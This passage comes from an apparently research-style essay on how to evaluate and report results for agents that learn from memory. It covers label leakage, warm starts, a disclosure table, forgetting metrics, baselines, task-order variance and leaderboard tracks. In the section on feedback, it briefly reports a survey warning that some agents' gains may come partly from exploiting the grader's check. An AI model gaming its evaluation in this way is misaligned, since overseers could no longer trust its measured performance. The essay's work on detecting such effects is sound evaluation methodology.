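| | Average success in one attempt | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
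| No memory | 58.5% ± 5.4 | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% ± 4.9 | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% ± 5.3 | 20 of 33 |

The first figure in the last column is 33 by construction, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. One round of updates barely changed the figure there, but ten rounds lowered it by 20 points, even though every source for the memory was correct.

The lessons had errors that a label can't prevent. The model merged puzzles that needed different rules, and it dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, as DeepSeek did with court fees in GDPevo. In ALFWorld, lessons about moving an object misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. With expert demonstrations from that game, memory updated in batches scored 17 to 38 points lower than memory written from the whole set at once.

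Another experiment kept the stream of puzzles fixed and restricted what the model could do when it updated its memory. Accuracy after 400 steps was as follows:

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons as it added new ones | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
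| Kept the past attempts and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Showing the model old lessons seems to have done more damage than rewriting, though Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. In their results, forbidding rewrites added 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well added another 20.0. A model that reads a faulty lesson while writing the next one may repeat the fault.

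Newer models had a related problem when they managed their own memory. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, still above its score without memory. The peaks are somewhat inflated, since the highest of many noisy scores on 50 puzzles is usually partly luck.

ACE had already described the same danger, so its Curator adds entries instead of rewriting the whole playbook. In one of the paper's AppWorld runs, Dynamic Cheatsheet shrank its memory from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single rewrite, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%. On AppWorld's normal test set, ACE averaged 70.3% with incremental updates and 56.9% without them, a difference of 13.4 points. Labels made a difference of 0.6 points on the same test set with the same model.

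In AppWorld, a researcher can improve memory more by changing the update rule than by adding correct labels. The size of the label effect also depends on the method. Correct labels may add very little if the model ruins its memory by rewriting it, but they could add much more if the memory preserves the lessons learned from them.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

No published comparison combines a controlled change of signal, enough repeats and tasks in which an agent acts in an environment. Such an experiment would run one memory method on one stream of tasks in five versions:

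| Version | What the memory writer receives after each answer |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing, because there is no memory |
| B | The agent's own verdict |
| C | The true verdict |
| D | The full reference answer |
| E | The true verdict, with errors inserted at random as often as the agent's own verdicts are wrong |

C minus B measures how much self-grading hurts performance. D minus C measures how much it helps to know the right answer as well as the verdict, two effects that ACE's published runs can't separate. E minus B shows whether an agent's systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones, which the test of ReasoningBank with simulated judges left open. To match the agent fully, version E should insert false successes and false failures at the agent's own rate for each.

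Everything else has to stay the same across the five versions, including the model, the prompts apart from the signal, the retrieval method and the number of attempts per task. A verdict must not affect how the program runs in a version that isn't supposed to have it. Each repeat should start with empty memory and use a new task order, which all five versions share. StreamBench's agents stored only attempts with a positive verdict, and a rule like that would have to be identical in B, C and E.

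The number of repeats needed depends on how much the results vary between repeats. After five repeats of 50 tasks, the estimated gain from adding ten expert labels to ACE still had an interval almost 15 points wide, which implies that the gain varied by about six points from one repeat to the next. Narrowing the interval to two points on either side would take about 37 repeats. Longer streams would reduce that number, as the X-ray experiment shows, but an agent task with dozens of tool calls costs far more than a multiple-choice question.

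The experiment should include one environment where most mistakes are visible, such as AppWorld, and one where many are hidden, such as tau2-bench. It should also include two update rules, one that keeps past attempts and one that rewrites lessons. Otherwise the result could be specific to an environment where labels are unnecessary or a method that uses them poorly.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports experiments on this scale for model training, with 814 runs in which small models learned to answer factual questions or abstain. Rewards came from an answer key, an LLM judge or the model's agreement with its own earlier answers. Rewarding self-agreement worked as well as the answer key. When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model memorised it for that question only. But one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about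 capitals of former states, and the model then refused 98% of new questions of that kind.

Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't show this loss. Memory may behave differently from trained weights, but averages could also hide losses in memory experiments, so these should report results by type of task. For example, a self-grading airline agent could reject every valid request to cancel a flight for medical reasons, and its average score would barely change if such requests were rare.

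## How to report results so the settings can be told apart

Readers can easily mistake one setting for another in ACE's AppWorld results. In Zhang and colleagues' main table, online ACE averages 59.5% without labels. In a later ablation table, online ACE averages only 56.1%, while a version with an "offline warmup" averages 59.5%. The two 59.5% rows match in all four component scores, so they almost certainly describe the same run. The main "online" result is therefore from a warm start, in which ACE began the test with a playbook it had written from the training tasks.

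Here are the results for DeepSeek-V3.1 with one extra column, for the memory at the start of the test:

| Method and setting | Labels | Memory when the test begins | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | none | 42.4 |
| ACE, offline | yes | written offline | 59.4 |
| ACE, offline | no | written offline | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | no | empty | 51.9 |
| ACE, online (main table) | no | written offline | 59.5 |
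| ACE, online (later table) | no | empty | 56.1 |

Without that column, readers could miss that ACE's 7.6-point lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet when both learn during the test falls to 4.2 points if ACE also starts with an empty memory, as Dynamic Cheatsheet normally does. They could also conclude that online writing is at least as good as offline writing, since 59.5% is above both offline scores, but online writing from an empty memory scores slightly below both.

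The paper also compares the 59.5% run with IBM's CUGA agent, which then led AppWorld's public leaderboard. On the harder test set, ACE's completion rate was 8.4 points higher on tasks and 0.7 points higher on scenarios, which are groups of related tasks that an agent must solve in full. By the same arithmetic, ACE with an empty memory would have been 3.8 points ahead on tasks but 5.0 points behind on scenarios. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison a rough reference and published both sets of ACE figures, but a reader has to compare two tables several pages apart to notice the difference.

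A warm start is fine, and here it added 3.4 points, but the label "online" doesn't describe it. The labels column is also unclear, because it has one mark per row and this run wrote memory in two phases. The row is marked "no labels", but a reader can't tell from that whether the offline phase used the training answers.

### Offline, online and offline-to-online

In their October 2026 survey, Zhou and colleagues sort evaluations into offline, online and offline-to-online, their name for a warm start. Their main example of offline-to-online evaluation is AWM's combined run on Mind2Web. Another is Mem²Evolve, which builds its first memory from either part of the benchmark it will be tested on or a different benchmark. ACE's best-known AppWorld result, 59.5%, also belongs in this group. The survey describes ACE as studying offline and online writing separately, which is true of its finance experiments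 but not of this result.

The three categories cover timing but not feedback, so the survey lists feedback in a separate column, which matters as much as the first. *Evo-Harness*, an August 2026 paper, describes a system that turns records of past tasks into reusable skills. It reports results for the same method with different feedback, using Claude Opus 4.6. The figures are pass rates in percent.

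| Feedback | CL-Bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no learned skills | 29.54 | 63.67 |
| The model's own verdict | 27.96 | 61.67 |
| Minimal feedback from the environment | 29.86 | 67.33 |
| Detailed feedback from the environment | 34.02 | 67.00 |

On CL-Bench, the method gains 4.5 points or loses 1.6, depending on the feedback. Even "feedback from the environment" is too vague, because the detailed feedback includes error messages, verifier outputs and test failures. A deployed agent would see the error messages but might not have the verifier.

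*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) marks which protocols return the grader's check to the agent and warns that their gains may come partly from exploiting that check. In one evaluation it covers, successes in the late rounds fell from 15 to 5 out of 36 when the agent no longer had the grader.

The setting can also change within a paper, so it should be described for each reported number rather than once per method or paper. Hu and colleagues froze their memory before the test on Mind2Web. On VitaBench 2.0, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, the memory started empty and grew during the test. It could store only subtasks that had earned the full reward, so its contents depended on the benchmark's scoring.

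### A disclosure table

The table below has eight rows, filled in for three results from earlier sections: ACE's 59.5% on AppWorld, StreamBench's Self-StreamICL on medical diagnosis, and Reflexion on HotpotQA.

| | ACE, "online" | Self-StreamICL | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the initial memory | Training tasks | None | None |
| Signal used for writing | Execution results during the test; unclear for the offline phase | True verdict | True verdict and the agent's own reflection |
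| Signal used for retries and stopping | No retries | No retries | True verdict |
| When labels are revealed | Never during the test; unclear for the offline phase | After the scored answer, as right or wrong | After each attempt, so before the final answer |
| Attempts per task | One | One | Repeated after each failure, up to a limit |
| Overlap with scored tasks | Separate training set; test tasks come in related groups | Many patients share a diagnosis | Memory comes from the same question |
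| Memory resets | No repeated runs reported | New memory for each dataset | New memory for each question |
| Task order | One shuffled order for all methods | Main order plus five shuffles | Irrelevant, since questions share no memory |

Readers can use this table whatever their view on using the benchmark's answers, because it only describes the run. Someone who allows labels only from unscored tasks will reject Self-StreamICL at the second row. Someone who allows labels after prediction will accept Self-StreamICL but reject Reflexion at the third row, unless the result counts only as an upper bound. The ACE column is the hardest to judge because two of its cells are unclear, and Zhang and colleagues could fill them in with a sentence.

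The row for attempts should give the number of attempts and the rule for combining their results. On VitaBench, Hu and colleagues ran each subtask three times. With Qwen3.6-27B, their agent succeeded in 29.1% of attempts on average, solved 49.9% of subtasks at least once, and solved 11.3% all three times. A reader who sees only the 49.9% figure would greatly overestimate how often a single attempt succeeds.

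Most rows have a precedent in published protocols. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) states which benchmark supplied feedback to the baseline systems (60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro) and which two were used only for scoring (50 tasks each). It lists every task and distinguishes an agent that runs available tests while solving a task from a system that receives the benchmark's results afterwards. SelfSuite's three regimes cover labels that decide when to retry, and EvoAgentBench specifies who may see which data. The overlap row follows a warning by Zhou and colleagues in the GDPevo paper that nearly identical training and test tasks may reward memorization.

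The row for the initial memory and the requirement of one table per reported number are inferences from the ACE and VitaBench cases, not published rules. The same is true of the recommendation, in the row on writing, that researchers should report how often the agent's verdicts were wrong if it grades itself. The official scorer can calculate this error rate after the run without telling the agent.

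### Which number answers which question

Readers need to know what the score measures as well as which setting was used. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeqMem-Eval, a framework that separates several questions about a memory that changes during a stream of T tasks. Let Mₜ be the memory when the agent first meets task xₜ, and let Acc(x; M) be 1 if the agent solves task x with memory M and 0 otherwise. In the last two rows, s is a number of later updates.

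| Question | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| How well did the agent do while it was learning? | Online accuracy | Average of Acc(xₜ; Mₜ) over the stream |
| How well does the finished memory work on new tasks? | Hold-out accuracy | Average of Acc(x; final memory) over tasks never used for writing |
| Do later updates help with earlier tasks? | Backward transfer | Average of Acc(xₜ; Mₜ₊ₛ) − Acc(xₜ; Mₜ) |
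| Does the agent lose abilities it had? | Forgetting | Average of the best accuracy on xₜ from Mₜ to Mₜ₊ₛ, minus Acc(xₜ; Mₜ₊ₛ) |

Backward transfer can hide forgetting. Suppose an airline agent repeats four old tasks as its memory changes:

| Task | First answer | Two updates later | Four updates later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a cheap fare | wrong | right | wrong |
| Change a seat | right | right | right |
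| Add a bag | wrong | wrong | right |
| Refund a delay | right | right | wrong |

The agent solves two of the four tasks at the start and two at the end, so backward transfer is zero. But it can no longer do two tasks it could do earlier, so forgetting is 0.5. An airline would want to know about both the new skill and the lost ones.

These repeated answers belong in a separate column and never in the main score, since they amount to a second pass.

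Online and hold-out accuracy can differ sharply. Dong and colleagues ran eight memory methods on six datasets, and the table shows some of their results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. In APIBench, the agent must write the right call to a machine-learning library. ExpeL stores successful attempts and draws general rules from them, and the table includes versions with one try and with up to three tries per task. G-Memory organizes past attempts in graphs.

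| | APIBench, online | APIBench, hold-out | ALFWorld, online | ALFWorld, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.5 | 67.8 | 52.9 | 75.0 |
| AWM | 73.9 | 65.0 | 51.4 | 58.3 |
| G-Memory | 80.8 | 67.5 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| ExpeL, one try | 70.6 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| ExpeL, up to three tries | 82.0 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 62.5 |

On APIBench, G-Memory gained 16.3 points during the stream and nothing on the hold-out set. The stream has 911 tasks, so the online gain is far larger than the noise, but the hold-out set has only 120, so a gain of a few points there could have gone unnoticed. The ALFWorld hold-out set has only 24 tasks, so ExpeL's apparent loss of 12.5 points there amounts to three tasks.

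The best method in this table also shows why the disclosure table needs a row for retries. According to the paper's pseudocode, the version of ExpeL with several tries compares each attempt with the reference answer and tries again if it was wrong. Its 79.3% on ALFWorld is therefore the result of a search with an oracle, whereas the one-try version's 59.3% is an ordinary online score. Dong and colleagues say they included the one-try version to separate the effect of memory from that of extra attempts. The other rows also differ in the signal they use, since G-Memory's evaluator uses the reference answer and AWM's does not.

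SeqMem-Eval also tracks how scores change during a run. The drop from the highest running accuracy to the final one is meant to show whether the memory got worse. On HumanEval, all eight methods with Qwen3-8B dropped by between 9 and 17 points, but this could equally mean that the early problems were easier. Every method received the problems in the same fixed order, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on it. Comparing the drop with that of an agent without memory on the same stream would help separate the two explanations.

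Their measure of forgetting has a similar problem. They found that forgetting generally increases with the number of later updates, but some increase would occur even if the memory never changed, because Qwen3-8B's sampling settings let its answers vary from one try to the next. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a task each time, its best result in four tries is right 94% of the time and its last result 50% of the time, so the formula gives forgetting of 0.44. With only two tries, it gives 0.25. The effect is smaller on most real tasks, where the chance of success is further from 50%. A researcher can estimate it by running an agent with no memory on the same tasks repeatedly, then subtract that agent's "forgetting" from the result.

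Dong and colleagues were surprised that updating the memory after a task often improved accuracy on that same task by less than five points. Some methods should be expected to show small gains. For example, the one-try version of ExpeL stores an attempt only if it was right, so a failed task adds no answer to the memory. A very large gain would be more worrying, because it could come from stored answers.

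### Baselines with the same help

The survey by Zhou and colleagues recommends reporting gains relative to the same system before it learned anything. Gao and colleagues also keep the task statement, tools, timeout and scoring the same within each EvoAgentBench comparison. But an agent with memory usually differs from the baseline in other ways too. It may have seen labels, and it spends more computation on each task.

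To control for labels, a researcher can give a plain agent the same information a memory method gets, but no method for turning it into lessons. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) does this in a benchmark where agents learn hidden rules by writing practice programs. One baseline is a frozen agent with an empty memory, and another puts all earlier practice programs and their feedback into the prompt. If a memory method beats the first baseline but not the second, the feedback was useful and the method added nothing to it. This outcome is realistic, since the previous section showed a plain log of past attempts beating ACE with labels in six of seven comparisons.

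Evaluations need a separate control for computation. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) compares a plain web agent with three online methods: AWM, ReasoningBank and Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which stores reusable Python functions. The plain agent could spend its tokens on more actions instead of memory or skills. It had up to 15 steps per task, with some duplicate text removed from its web pages, while the other methods had up to 10. The table gives average success on 655 WebArena tasks over three runs, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets. The token counts include those used to write and retrieve memory.

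| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 44.8% (73.6) | 32.7% (90.2) | 42.1% (95.5) |
| AWM | 39.3% (99.3) | 27.0% (88.5) | 38.0% (115.0) |
| ASI | 41.0% (107.3) | 29.0% (99.8) | 40.2% (125.8) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (82.6) | 24.6% (81.0) | 37.0% (101.9) |

The plain agent had the highest success rate with every model and used the fewest tokens with two of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, it used slightly more tokens than AWM and ReasoningBank. Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that the match in token use is therefore only approximate.

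The extra steps don't explain the whole result. With Gemini and 10 steps, the plain agent without shortened pages averaged about 41.4% across the same tasks, so the three memory methods gained nothing even with equal steps. Poor memory quality is probably part of the reason. On the shopping tasks with Gemini, 49.5% of AWM's attempts to write a workflow followed tasks that the agent had failed, and 52.9% of the tasks ReasoningBank had marked as successes were failures. Readers need error rates like these to interpret a label-free result.

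Memory also uses tokens beyond the calls that write it. On the shopping tasks, AWM's workflow module used about 6,000 tokens per task, but adding the workflows to the agent's prompt raised the tokens used for acting from about 48,000 to 64,000. A paper that counts only the module's tokens would understate how many tokens memory uses.

The study doesn't show that memory is useless. On WorkArena-L1, a set of office-software tasks, ReasoningBank and the plain agent both scored 55.6%, and Hajimiri and colleagues note that their tasks seldom require information from many earlier ones. An airline with fixed rules and thousands of similar requests might benefit much more from memory. The study also tested only online methods, and the tokens used to write an offline memory can be spread over years of use. Reports should count all the tokens and include a plain agent with about the same budget.

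### Orders, repeats and intervals

Even a fair baseline can mislead if each agent runs only once. Hajimiri and colleagues ran their plain agent with Gemini three times on the shopping tasks. It solved 54.0% of them at least once and 42.2% all three times, so about one task in eight succeeded in some runs and failed in others with no memory involved.

With memory, an early success or failure can also affect everything that follows. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) repeated ReasoningBank's WebArena experiment with newer models. With GPT-5-mini, the overall gain over no memory was not statistically significant after three runs (p = 0.23) or after six (p = 0.07), and memory made the results more variable in five of six domains. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best and worst runs on the GitLab tasks differed by 9.4 points, more than the largest overall gain in the original ReasoningBank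 table (8.3 points).

Task order adds to this variation. In the same paper, ReasoningBank with GPT-OSS-120B scored below the agent without memory when the task order was shuffled. On ALFWorld, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 from the model's random sampling. If the two are independent, the total is √(1.8² + 1.1²) = 2.1 points. A researcher who repeats the experiment five times in the same order would measure only the sampling variation and report error bars about half as wide as they should be. Each repeat should therefore use a new order.

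Task order can affect offline memory too, because the training tasks arrive in some order. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled the training stream, froze the memory built from each ordering, and tested every memory on the same HumanEval problems. Dynamic Cheatsheet's results varied noticeably with training order.

Order doesn't always change the conclusion. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) measured how well memory helps a system predict an agent's next steps, rather than task success. The best type of memory sometimes changed with the order, but the best memory setting beat no memory in all three orders on all six benchmarks. Reporting results for several orders lets readers see whether a gain is robust, like this one, or due to a lucky order.

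In each repeat, the agents being compared should run the tasks in the same order, so that a researcher can subtract their scores within that repeat, as Asgari and colleagues did for SelfSuite. Suppose an agent with memory beats one without it by 6, 2, 5, −1 and 3 points in five repeats. The mean difference is 3 points and the standard deviation is 2.7. The 95% interval is 3 ± 2.78 × 2.7/√5, or about −0.4 to 6.4 points, where 2.78 is the standard multiplier for five repeats. The agent with memory scored higher in four of the five repeats, but the interval includes zero, so the data are still compatible with no benefit.

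A confidence interval for an online run should use the whole stream as its unit. Treating 500 tasks as 500 independent measurements makes the interval too narrow, because one bad memory entry can cause many later failures.

### What leaderboards should do

A leaderboard puts results from different laboratories in one ranking, so a difference in setting can do more harm there than in a paper. These proposals are inferences from the evidence above, not existing leaderboard rules. The first is to have separate tracks:

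- **Frozen memory:** the agent writes memory only from unscored tasks, and it stays fixed during the test.
- **Stream with feedback:** the benchmark reveals an answer or verdict after each scored answer.
- **Stream without ground truth:** the agent learns only from what it could observe in use.
- **Oracle ceilings:** ground truth may decide when to retry. The leaderboard lists these results without ranking them.

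Systems with a warm start could enter either stream track if they also report their score from an empty memory. ACE would then have two AppWorld entries, 56.1% from an empty memory and 59.5% from a warm start, and readers could choose the one that suits their comparison. Each entry should also show the gain over the same model without memory. Otherwise, a strong model with a useless memory could lead the table.

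Leaderboards should also ask for the initial memory, the final memory, some copies saved along the way, and a log of the calls that wrote them. Logs revealed the test tasks in the τ-bench example file, and SCRIBE's submission lacked the logs its reviewer needed.

If the memory file is published along with everything else, future models could learn test answers from it, because memory written during a stream with feedback may contain correct answers. The submitter can instead send the file privately to the maintainers and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

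Third, the maintainers should re-run some entries from an empty memory, with the tasks in a new order. For the frozen track, they would repeat the writing stage from the training tasks. A score far below the submitted range would suggest that the original memory contained something the declared procedure can't produce, though it could also mean that the submitter reported the best of many runs.

Online runs also need a rule for crashes. If a website fails during a task, a plain agent can repeat that task later, but a memory agent will have already continued to other tasks without the experience. Hajimiri and colleagues repeated such tasks immediately, which is sensible. The log should record each repetition, because crashes could otherwise be used as an excuse for a second attempt.

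### A minimum version

Measuring forgetting exactly on a stream of 500 tasks takes about 125,000 answers, because each task must be tested with every later version of the memory. Dong and colleagues reduce this by testing only at a few chosen intervals. With five intervals, the same stream needs at most 2,500 extra answers. Memory runs are also slow because each task has to wait for the previous one, whereas an agent without memory can attempt all the tasks in parallel.

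Many papers can leave forgetting out. A useful minimum for a benchmark with 500 tasks would be:

1. Fill in the disclosure table for each main result, and publish the outcome of every task.
2. Set aside 100 tasks, chosen so that no near-copies remain in the stream.
3. Run the memory agent on the other 400 in three different orders, each time from its declared initial memory.
4. Freeze each final memory and test it on the 100 tasks.
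5. Run the same agent without memory three times on all 500 tasks, and report the total tokens for both agents.

This takes 3,000 task attempts, half of them without memory, compared with 1,000 for one run of each agent on the full benchmark. Three repeats are too few to establish a small gain, but they would reveal a ten-point difference between orders. The 100 new tasks would show whether a large online gain disappears when the stream ends, as G-Memory's did on APIBench.

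A laboratory that can run an experiment only once can still complete the first step, which requires almost no computation, and report that it did a single run. The first row of the disclosure table alone would have prevented the misreading of ACE's AppWorld result.
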